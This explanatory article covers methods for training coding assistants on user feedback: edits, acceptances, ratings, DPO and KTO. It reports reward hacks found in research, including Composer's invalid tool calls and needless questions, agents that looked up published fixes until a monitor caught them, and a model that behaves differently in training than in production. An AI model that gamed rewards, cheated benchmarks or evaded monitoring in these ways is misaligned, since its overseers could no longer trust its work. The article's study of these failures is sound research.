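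Randomisation can also isolate much smaller changes. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments that keep the model checkpoint fixed and vary one part of the editor software. One of them removes a 200-millisecond delay before stored suggestions appear. Even a delay that short could affect whether people accept a suggestion, and a monthly trend would mix its effect with those of other changes.

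In 2020, Facebook randomly assigned its programmers, about 2,000 per group, to completion models trained on different data. Those whose model was trained on logged completions accepted 6.2% more suggestions per day than those whose model was trained on finished code from the company's repository.

Bibaev and colleagues also labeled a name on the completion list as correct if the user chose it or typed it out, and labeled the other names as wrong. In the live test, 246 users received the trained ranking and 231 the old one. Users typed out a name that was already on the list in 34.6% of sessions with the trained ranking, compared with 41.6% with the old one. They picked a name from the list in 29.2% of sessions, compared with 24.7%, but this difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. For later rounds, JetBrains set aside a third group of users to supply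 new training data, so that models would not be tested on the same users whose data had trained them.

A similar test of Echo would need three groups of users in the same weeks. One would get the baseline, and another a model trained on 50,000 additional examples of users' final code. The third would get a model trained on 50,000 additional examples cut from ordinary repositories, matched to the users' examples in trimming, length and share of empty outputs. Without the third group, it is hard to tell whether the gain came from what users wrote or from how long the teacher made the suggestions.

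### Whether the final code is the right answer

Dong and colleagues argue that programmers turn flawed proposals into correct code because they are responsible for the result. They call the code that remains "irrefutable ground truth" for the earlier request. The first part of the argument is reasonable, since most programmers need their code to work. But Echo records only that the user moved on, and they may have left a half-finished function to repair another file. The pipeline never runs the code, and a syntax check will catch a broken line but not a missing case.

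Quick fixes are harder to catch. In the train example, `return 0` stops the crash, but a day without trips now appears in the report as a day without delays. Perhaps the programmer needed the report before a meeting and meant to fix the code later. The code passes every check, and the model learns to write it for other people. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a temporary compromise and want a better system for judging quality. A malicious user could also leave such code on purpose.

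More data would not solve this problem, according to the theory in Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Let π₀ be the original model's distribution of responses, π₁ the distribution after users have edited them, and π* the ideal distribution. Suppose that, whatever the model writes, the user turns it into the best possible response with a probability of at least γ. With some further assumptions about how people edit,

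D(π₁, π*) ≤ (1 − γ) · D(π₀, π*).

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. At most a tenth of the original distance remains after editing if γ is 0.9, but as much as nine tenths may remain if γ is 0.1. Fine-tuning on edited text moves the model towards π₁, so more examples of partly repaired code only make the model better at producing such code.

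When a programmer abandons work, the effect depends on when they delete the code. If they delete it before leaving the gap, Echo finds the gap empty and will probably discard the example, because the context seems to call for code. If they delete it later, Echo has already stored the code as the right answer. In Liang and colleagues' data, the recorded edits to a completion spanned a median of 50 minutes, so late changes are common.

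The suggestion influences the final code. Liang and colleagues found that in 36% of cases, less than 5% of the final code was the developer's own addition. A programmer who would have written a loop may accept a different solution because it is already on the screen and looks good enough. The final code then shows what the programmer was willing to keep, and training on it mostly reinforces what the model already does. A provider could measure this effect by withholding suggestions for a small random sample of requests and comparing the code people write unaided with the code they produce when shown suggestions.

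Liang and colleagues also trained six small models to predict the final version of code from the original suggestion and the developer's first edit. Training made the predictions more similar to what developers wrote, but the improvement was smallest for changes to what the code does. The trained models also became too likely to add nothing after the developer's edit when more was needed, which accounted for 26% of their errors. On 15 problems that the researchers wrote by hand, the best trained model scored 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was given only three examples in its prompt. The results suggest that small models learn the form of developers' edits more easily than the reasons for them.

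Even good final code may be an unfair target if nobody could have predicted it from the original context. Zed, which makes a code editor, records the code around the cursor once the user has stopped editing it for ten seconds. Kunkle (2026), in *How We Built Zeta2*, calls this record very noisy, because users change their minds and agents sometimes rewrite the whole region. Zed has been experimenting with a filter that runs its own model about 50 times on the original context and compares the outputs with what the user eventually wrote. If every output is far off, the user probably changed direction. If an output is nearly identical, the model has little left to learn from the example. The most useful examples are the near misses, such as a call to a function newer than the model's training data.

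Even then, Zed generally trains on the prediction closest to the user's code rather than on the code itself. For the model it released in 2026, it did not use the final code at all. According to Zed's *how we developed zeta2*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the target edits for about 100,000 situations that users had agreed to share. The new model's acceptance rate was 30% better than its predecessor's, although Zed had also changed the underlying model and given it more context. Sonnet often deleted the user's latest keystrokes as if they were mistakes, and Zed had to revise Sonnet's instructions repeatedly. Tencent and Zed both reported higher acceptance, although they took opposite positions on whether a model should copy its users. Neither has published a direct comparison of the two methods.

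A weaker premise is easier to defend: the final code is usually better than the suggestion it replaced, even if it is not the best possible code. The provider can then use the two versions as a pair for direct preference optimisation. Misra and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on two writing tasks, with a language model playing the user. Some simulated users corrected everything they disliked, and others corrected only part of it. The researchers then measured how much a thorough user still had to change, relative to the length of the response:

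| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| Preference for the edited text | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Both at once | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |

Fine-tuning on partial edits hardly helped with summaries, as the theory predicts. Preference training did better there, but made the model worse when the edits were thorough. Combining the two worked best for summaries, and preference training alone worked best for emails. These results show that a method's success can depend on how thoroughly users repair what they are given, which Echo does not measure. Neither task involved code or real users, so the experiment can't establish which method would suit a code assistant.

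## Learning from acceptance, rejection and ratings

An acceptance, rejection or rating does not show the model a better output to imitate, so the training program has to use the verdict itself to adjust the model's probabilities. Cursor does this with reinforcement learning while people are using the tool. Other developers store the verdicts and train on them later, often with preference optimisation.

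### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor wanted Tab to stop distracting users with suggestions they would reject. Copilot had used a separate filter for this, but Cursor trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward: +0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

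0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

In this example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For any other threshold τ, the rewards would be 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection. The model never has to output an estimate of the chance of acceptance.

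The 25% threshold is an illustration, and Cursor has not published the one Tab uses. The simplified reward also gives a closing bracket as much credit as a ten-line function. GitHub had this problem with the original Copilot, which it optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. It found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and it now also optimises for the number of characters that users accept and keep. Cursor's real reward accounts for the suggestion's size and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there.

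### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, because it determines which action to take in each situation. Let J(θ) be the average reward that the policy earns with weights θ. The policy gradient theorem, which ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* gives in its account of Tab, states that

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

Here s is the state, which consists of the user's code and cursor position. The action a is either a suggestion or the decision to show nothing, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in state s. R(s, a) is the reward. ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. E is the average over the states that occur in use and the actions that this same model takes in them.

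For a single state, the proof starts from the average reward, which is the sum of π(a | s) · R(s, a) over all possible actions. Its gradient is the sum of ∇π(a | s) · R(s, a). Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, this equals the sum of π(a | s) · R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s), which is the average in the theorem.

The result is useful because a provider can estimate the average from its logs. Users supply R by accepting or rejecting suggestions, and standard software computes ∇ log π. The provider doesn't need to know how users would have reacted to suggestions that Tab didn't show. The training program then moves the weights a small step in the estimated direction, which makes accepted suggestions more probable and rejected ones less so.

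The policy has to act partly at random for this to work. If Tab never showed suggestions in a certain type of file, it would receive no reactions there, and it would continue to show none even after its suggestions had become good enough.

The estimate is also noisy. A suggestion with a 26% chance of acceptance is barely worth showing, with an average reward of 0.01, but each reward is either 0.75 or −0.25. An average of 0.01 would be two standard errors above zero only after about 7,700 reactions.

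### Why old reactions mislead

The theorem requires on-policy data, which is data generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. An invented example shows what goes wrong otherwise. For some type of request, the model writes either suggestion A, with an average reward of 0.15, or suggestion B, with an average reward of 0.05. Training adjusts a score that determines how probable A is. The gradient of log π with respect to this score is 1 − π(A) when the model has written A and −π(A) when it has written B.

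Suppose the model writes A in 10 of 100 requests and B in the other 90. The update to the score is then proportional to

10 × 0.15 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.05 × 0.1 = +0.90,

so A becomes more probable, as it should. A is rare, but the larger gradient compensates for this. Later the model has improved and writes A half the time. If the provider reuses the same 100 reactions, both gradients now have a size of 0.5, and the update is

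10 × 0.15 × 0.5 − 90 × 0.05 × 0.5 = −1.50.

This pushes the model back towards the worse suggestion, merely because the old version wrote it so often.

Importance sampling can correct the calculation by multiplying each reaction by the suggestion's new probability divided by its old one. This ratio is 5 for A and about 0.56 for B. The update becomes +2.50, the correct value for the new model. But the ten reactions to A now count as fifty, so one lucky acceptance has five times as much influence. Cursor instead deploys each new version of Tab and collects fresh reactions to it, so it needs to release checkpoints within hours. A tool with few users could not do the same because each batch would take too long to collect.

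### What happened to Tab

The Tab model that Cursor trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), as with Copilot's next-edit feature in May 2025.

The reward was designed to cut unwanted suggestions, but, as with Echo, the acceptance rate could have risen without the code improving. ZenML raises the same objection and notes that Cursor does not say whether the 28% is relative or absolute, or how it trained the previous model. Jackson and colleagues also give no sample size or margin of error, and do not say whether they assigned users to the two models at random. To separate the effect of better code from that of better timing, Cursor could show both models' suggestions to random users in the same situations, including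 some where the new model would normally show nothing.

### Composer's live training

Cursor applied the method to an agent, Composer. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor converts billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues write that this speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even so, the reward is noisy enough that they need large batches to see progress.

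In March 2026, Cursor reported A/B test results for Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are small, but they may accumulate for a company that trains several times a day. If 20% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied and the change is relative, the share would have fallen to about 19.4%, or one fewer complaint in every 160 follow-ups. Cursor has enough traffic to detect a change of this size, but it does not report the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error, the starting levels, or how many training cycles separated the two versions.

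It is harder to tell what caused the changes. People may complain less because the agent answers faster, even if its code is no better. The first two measures also closely resemble Composer's training signals, so they could improve without the work improving. For example, Composer at one point learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward. Independent measures, such as the number of bugs found a month later or a blind review of the code, would be more convincing. A control group using a model given the same amount of extra training in simulation would show how much the live feedback contributed.

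### An open reproduction without users

Outsiders can rebuild Cursor's method, though they can't repeat its experiments without its traffic. In October 2025, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* described an open version by the developers of RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning. They modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. If a user studies a long suggestion for eleven seconds before accepting it, the tool has already reported a rejection.

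The team chose a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that uses each reward as it arrives. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, generates several outputs for the same prompt and rewards each by how far it beats the group's average. Live use normally produces one output and one reaction, so there is no group to compare. PPO also limits how far a single batch can change the probability of an output, which guards against the noise.

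The published results use scores from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because the team did not have enough real users. It rated completions from 0 to 10. The team used 3,000 Python examples for training and 1,000 for testing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.532 to 6.897, passing the 6.545 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series without this training.

The comparison favours the small model because, unlike the large one, it was trained on scores from the same judge, DeepSeek. The small model may have learned DeepSeek's preferences as well as how to complete code better. The experiment shows that the training software works and that a small model can learn quickly from single scores, but it can't confirm the results Cursor got with programmers.

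### Reward models for rare ratings

Users react to nearly every suggestion Tab shows. Ratings are much rarer, so a provider may train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score any number of outputs that no user has seen.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Meta's general chatbot. Users gave about 0.1% of replies a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply had received a heart, using a million examples selected so that 10% had one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test did not show whether the scores would stay accurate once a model was trained to raise them.

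The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | 95% confidence interval | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
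| 0 | Baseline | – | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | +0.7% to +19% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | +19% to +37% | −16% | 2.8% |

Unlike Cursor, Han and colleagues report enough for readers to judge the uncertainty in their results. The smaller gain could be close to zero. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can add many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider.

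The last two columns show what got worse. Users often add a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship advice and casual chat. A coding agent trained on thumbs up in the same way might write friendlier summaries of its work without writing better code.

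Augment Code, another maker of coding tools, trained a reward model on a more common signal, developers' own editing. In *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, Dong (2024) describes how the company recorded sequences of text changes and the state of the whole project from its own developers and from users who had opted in. Dong compares the gain to that from doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data, although a chart caption in the article refers to twice as much data. Augment Code later attributed a more modest gain of 1.3% to this training, compared with 1.5% to a better base model and 2.6% to including the user's recent edits in the model's input.

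*The Verification Horizon* argues against reward models for coding agents. The Qwen team says users' intentions vary so much that a reward model can only hold a fixed, simplified version of them, and a stronger agent will learn to exploit the difference between that version and what users want. Frequent retraining on new feedback would reduce the problem, but the team chose to train directly on users' verdicts, which preference optimisation makes possible.

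### Direct preference optimisation: learning from pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, needs two outputs for the same prompt x, one the user preferred (y⁺) and one the user did not (y⁻). If a programmer dismisses a function for parsing dates, asks again and accepts the second attempt, the two attempts form a pair.

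As in Span-KTO, r(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) compares the model in training with its frozen copy. For each pair, the training program minimises

L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]),

with σ and β also as in Span-KTO. Before training, both values of r are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training raises r(y⁺) to 2 and lowers r(y⁻) to −3, the loss falls to about 0.47.

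The formula comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from π₀. If R(x, y) is the user's true reward for an output and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute it in practice. But Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the expression inside σ.

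The cancellation works only when both outputs answer the same prompt, so the provider of a coding tool can't pair a suggestion that one user accepted with one that another user rejected in a different file. Pairs that answer the same prompt are scarce because programmers usually see one suggestion at a time. Some chatbots show two answers side by side and let the user choose the better one, but Dong considers that too disruptive while coding.

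The loss also depends only on the difference between the two values of r. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss as 2 and −3, even though an r of −1 means that training has made the preferred output less probable. A provider therefore needs to check both that the loss is falling and that the model still writes the preferred output.

DPO can reuse stored pairs repeatedly without deploying a new model to users, but the age of the data still matters. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that produced the outputs as the reference model π₀. When that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred outputs and use it as π₀.

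### KTO: learning from a single thumb

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only one output and a verdict of good or bad, which suits a tool that shows one suggestion at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the psychologists' finding that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. With r defined as before, the loss is

λ₊ · [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for an output with a thumbs up, and
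λ₋ · [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for an output with a thumbs down.

The reference point z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from π₀. To estimate z with little computation, the training program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the output for a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If training only made all outputs of a certain style more probable, z would rise along with r and the loss would hardly improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved outputs. Span-KTO is a variant of this method.

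The weights λ₊ and λ₋ correct for unequal numbers of positive and negative verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ₊ times the number of positive examples is 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ₋ times the number of negative ones. If λ₋ is 1 and users accept 30% of suggestions, λ₊ should be between about 2.3 and 3.5. In the Qwen team's conversations, where negative messages outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one, λ₊ should be between about 5.7 and 8.6. The weights can't correct for satisfied users who never respond.

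KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though its training data came from splitting the preference pairs into single verdicts. On a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO without 90% of the positive examples still did at least as well as DPO with all the data. Another test kept only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. In GPT-4's evaluation, the KTO model's answers beat reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so the two were about equal.

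The evidence for code is weaker. On mathematical word problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they scored 30.9% and 30.1%, a difference of about one problem. The feedback in these experiments came from general conversation datasets, not from programmers at work.

DPO and KTO treat surprising feedback in opposite ways. DPO changes the weights most for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. KTO changes them most when r is near z, and hardly at all when r is far from z. When β(r − z) is 5 or −5, the change is less than 3% of its maximum. This helps when a user carelessly approves a terrible suggestion, because KTO largely ignores approvals that conflict strongly with what the model has learned. But KTO may also ignore a user's approval of a good technique that the model had come to avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge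 this risk and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

Users can also disagree. Suppose 60% prefer suggestion A, 40% prefer B, and DPO's β is 0.1. According to a theorem in *KTO*, the model that best fits DPO's objective will still write B more often than A if the original model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B. Under KTO, if favorable and unfavorable verdicts have equal weight, each update makes A more likely relative to B. This matters for questions of style, where each side may have many users and neither is wrong.

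### One verdict after hours of work

An agent may take hundreds of steps before the user responds. If it takes actions a₁, …, a_T in states s₁, …, s_T and receives a single reward R at the end, the policy gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[R · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].

The update multiplies every action by the same R. If the agent makes 199 sensible choices and one bad one, and the user rejects the work, the update makes all 200 less probable. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame.

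Over many tasks, the errors partly cancel, because sensible actions appear in successes as well as failures, whereas harmful ones appear more often in failures. But this takes a lot of data. If skipping a test lowered the chance of approval from 70% to 65%, detecting this reliably would take about 1,400 tasks in which the agent skipped the test and another 1,400 in which it didn't, even if nothing else differed between them.

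Users also give feedback less often on long tasks. Composer has usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect users of future agents to return every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will be "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will judge a finished result. Such feedback is better evidence of whether the agent did what the user wanted, but it contains less information about how the agent should have worked.

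The delay also conflicts with the need for on-policy data. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five, the feedback arrives after a newer checkpoint has replaced the model that began the task. A batch that closes after five hours would also contain many quick tasks and hardly any long ones, so the model would learn mostly from quick tasks. Cursor could wait longer between updates, or correct for old data, which would add noise.

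A provider can also apply each verdict to less of the conversation. The Qwen team applies it only to the work on one request. That still covers many steps, but training on such verdicts with Span-KTO seems to have improved the agent's habits. On benchmark tasks that the agent failed to solve, another AI agent scored its efficiency 34.5% higher after Span-KTO than after ordinary fine-tuning, and its communication 26.5% higher. On solved tasks, no score rose by more than 6.8%.

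Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a more precise method for runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error and carries on, that one failed call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore goes back to that turn and inserts a short hint into the model's input, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability, perhaps 2% instead of 30%. The training program then adjusts the model so that, without the hint, its probabilities at that turn move closer to those it had with the hint. The reward for the whole run still applies.

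The method needs something to locate the mistake and supply the hint. This is easy when the agent calls a missing tool, because the call produces an error message. It is much harder when the agent misunderstands the task at the start and then works competently on the wrong thing for hours. A user's complaint might identify the mistake, but *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not report training on hints from users. It also gives no separate figure for how much the method improved the model.

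SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and had renamed the product Grok Build by December, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained the model Grok 4.7 in a longer reinforcement learning run that shifted training further towards problems that take many hours.

User feedback can influence such a run without serving as the reward. A 2026 talk on Composer at the conference AI Engineer described two loops. In the outer loop, developers use feedback and live measurements to learn which behaviours matter, then build evaluations and harder training tasks around them. In the inner loop, the model trains on those tasks with rewards the developers designed. This avoids waiting hours for feedback, but the model is again training in a simulated environment. In an interview in Sequoia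 Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently during training than in production.

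## Why honest approval can reward bad code

Users can approve bad code in good faith, and training on their approval then makes the model write more of it. For example, a programmer might try out a new login page, find that it works and accept it without noticing that it stores passwords in plain text. Such feedback can fail through noise, bias or reward hacking, and collecting more of it corrects only for noise.

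### Noise, bias and reward hacking

Suppose an output y has a true value V(y), which includes its effects on security and on whoever maintains the code later. One user's reaction produces the reward

R(y) = V(y) + b(y) + ε.

The last term, ε, is noise, a random error that averages to zero, such as a click on the wrong button. The middle term, b(y), is bias, an error that remains no matter how many users react. It is positive for outputs that look better than they are.

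Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of the model's outputs, which equals the average of V plus the average of b. Reward hacking occurs when the gain comes from b, so the model moves towards outputs that the reward overrates without writing better code. The model does not need to intend to cheat, because training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

For example, suppose a model can write a database query in two ways, and users approve version A 70% of the time and version B 60% of the time. With 20 reactions to each, B will get more approvals than A about one time in five by chance. With 1,000 reactions to each, this will almost never happen. The extra data solves the problem if A really is the better version. But suppose A is shorter and easier to read, and has a flaw users can't see that lets an attacker read the whole database. The extra data then makes it nearly certain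 that training will favour the insecure version. If the model starts to write A more often as a result, the bias has led to reward hacking.

The provider's own labelling can add both noise and bias. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in chatbot conversations that they had already labelled by hand. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. Such mistakes are noise if they are random. If the labelling model misses polite complaints more often than rude ones, the reward is biased towards outputs that polite users dislike, because those outputs are penalised less often.

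### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that Composer learned during its live training. Both exploited actions that carried no penalty.

In the first case, Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average. If Composer makes an invalid tool call instead, Cursor discards the example and the model receives no negative reward.

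The habit could spread even though no broken call earned a positive reward. On difficult tasks, most valid attempts failed, so the policy gradient made them less probable. Because probabilities add up to 1, the broken calls became more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the problem.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. A risky edit could earn a negative reward, but a clarifying question could not, because it contained no code to penalise. So Composer learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. The reward never made asking another question worse than editing, so without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing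 rate, but it has not published the new formula.

The same arithmetic is useful in Tab, which should offer no suggestion when one would probably fail. Asking a question can also be the right choice for an agent. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work or interrupted it in half of all turns. A provider that penalised every question might therefore make its agent worse. The provider needs to know whether the request was ambiguous, and it can't tell that from the editing rate.

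### Cursor's case for learning from live users

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a gap. But they argue that live users make hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users want working code and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw in the training system.

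The claim about simulation is too strong, because developers can catch many hacks without any users. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team trained agents to fix bugs in real projects and found that some of them looked up the published fix instead. The team added a monitor that checks each agent's commands, network access and edits for such shortcuts, and lowers the reward when it finds one. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share they passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The second share includes tasks passed with shortcuts that the monitor missed, so the true improvement may be smaller.

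Users want code that works, and they usually also want it to be secure and easy to change, but they can't check those last two qualities by running it once. The code can also affect people who don't use the tool. If a shop's website leaks its customers' addresses, those customers had no opportunity to reject the code.

The most important premise is that the reward captures what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model almost by definition. But Composer's reward comes from users' reactions, which typically arrive within an hour of an edit, and many defects take longer to appear:

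| Defect | When someone is likely to notice | Likely feedback before then |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes at once | Within minutes | A complaint |
| A rare input gives the wrong result | Days or months later | Approval |
| The same logic appears in several places | When someone has to change it | Approval, and the code survives |
| An attacker can get in | At a security review, after an attack, or never | Approval, and the code survives |

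Suppose an agent copies a tax calculation into four files instead of writing one shared function. The code works, and the user accepts it. A year later the tax rate changes, and a colleague updates only three of the four copies. The colleague may never have used the agent, and by then the provider probably can't connect the mistake to the original output. Even 30 days is a long delay in live training, because at one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could train 144 versions in that time. Measuring whether code survives doesn't help much either, because people often leave badly organised code alone for fear of breaking it.

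A hack works as a bug report only if somebody notices it. Both of Composer's known hacks, issuing broken calls and asking needless questions, obstructed the work. Even so, Cursor caught the second by watching the editing rate, and does not mention complaints from users. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses the term invisible failure for cases where the output is wrong but the user doesn't react, and may even thank the AI. A hack that produced invisible failures would improve both feedback measures Cursor reports, because users would complain less and leave more of the code in place.

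The Qwen team goes further than Cursor and calls users the most faithful verifiers. As evidence, it reports that a language model judged 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable. But if both the engineer and the model missed a security hole, the approval would still count as reasonable.

### Whether developers notice insecure code

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task gave the engineers a reason to think about it. None asked for secure code in their first prompt, although they had just discussed security.

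Only two of the 14 engineers caught a security problem that the instructions had not mentioned. One saw that a new function for updating profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change another person's profile. The second asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its response included denial-of-service attacks, which the engineer hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or said they were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Engineers who had started their careers before AI tools became common did no better than the rest.

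In the example of the two database queries, feedback favours the safe version, B, only if more than one in seven users spot the flaw in A and reject it, because one in seven would lower A's approval rate from 70% to B's 60%. Two engineers out of 14 is one in seven, but with so few people the true share could be from about 2% to 43%. The setting may also have mattered, as one participant was satisfied with the result but said he would not have been satisfied with it at work. Stricter reviews at work would only partly solve the problem, because a programmer often accepts code in the editor well before anyone reviews it.

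A more reassuring study, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), had 159 developers recruited through a freelance platform build part of a web application with user accounts. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Gemini and the third used the paid version. The researchers scored each submission from 0 to 5 for security and found no significant difference between the groups. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

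The researchers had told all participants to pay attention to security, which users of coding tools often don't do unprompted. They also chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so the study could have missed a small one. More importantly, the study compared code written with and without AI, and did not test whether developers could recognise a flaw in the model's code. Even if a model makes security mistakes only as often as people do, training will reward those mistakes if users approve them.

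Earlier experiments, which used much older models, had mixed results on whether AI makes code less secure. Jost and colleagues cite one by Sandoval and colleagues, in which students with an AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. In another, by Asare and colleagues, people using Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder problems. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Their overconfidence is the more worrying finding for training, because people who wrongly believe their code is secure will approve it.

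Records of real projects suggest that survival is also a poor guide to security. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known types of flaw, on each project before and after every commit:

| Who wrote the committed code | New flaws per 1,000 lines | Agent-written code that survived into commits |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | – |
| People and an agent | 0.15 | 55.9% |
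| An agent, almost entirely | 0.47 | 65.0% |

A reward based on survival would therefore have been highest where flaws were most common. Agents may not have caused the whole difference, since people may give them different kinds of work. Semgrep also raises false alarms and misses flaws that depend on how a whole application works. Tests that attack the finished program can find more of these flaws. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites results from BaxBench, a benchmark that uses such tests, in which about half of the web backends that worked correctly were still open to attack.

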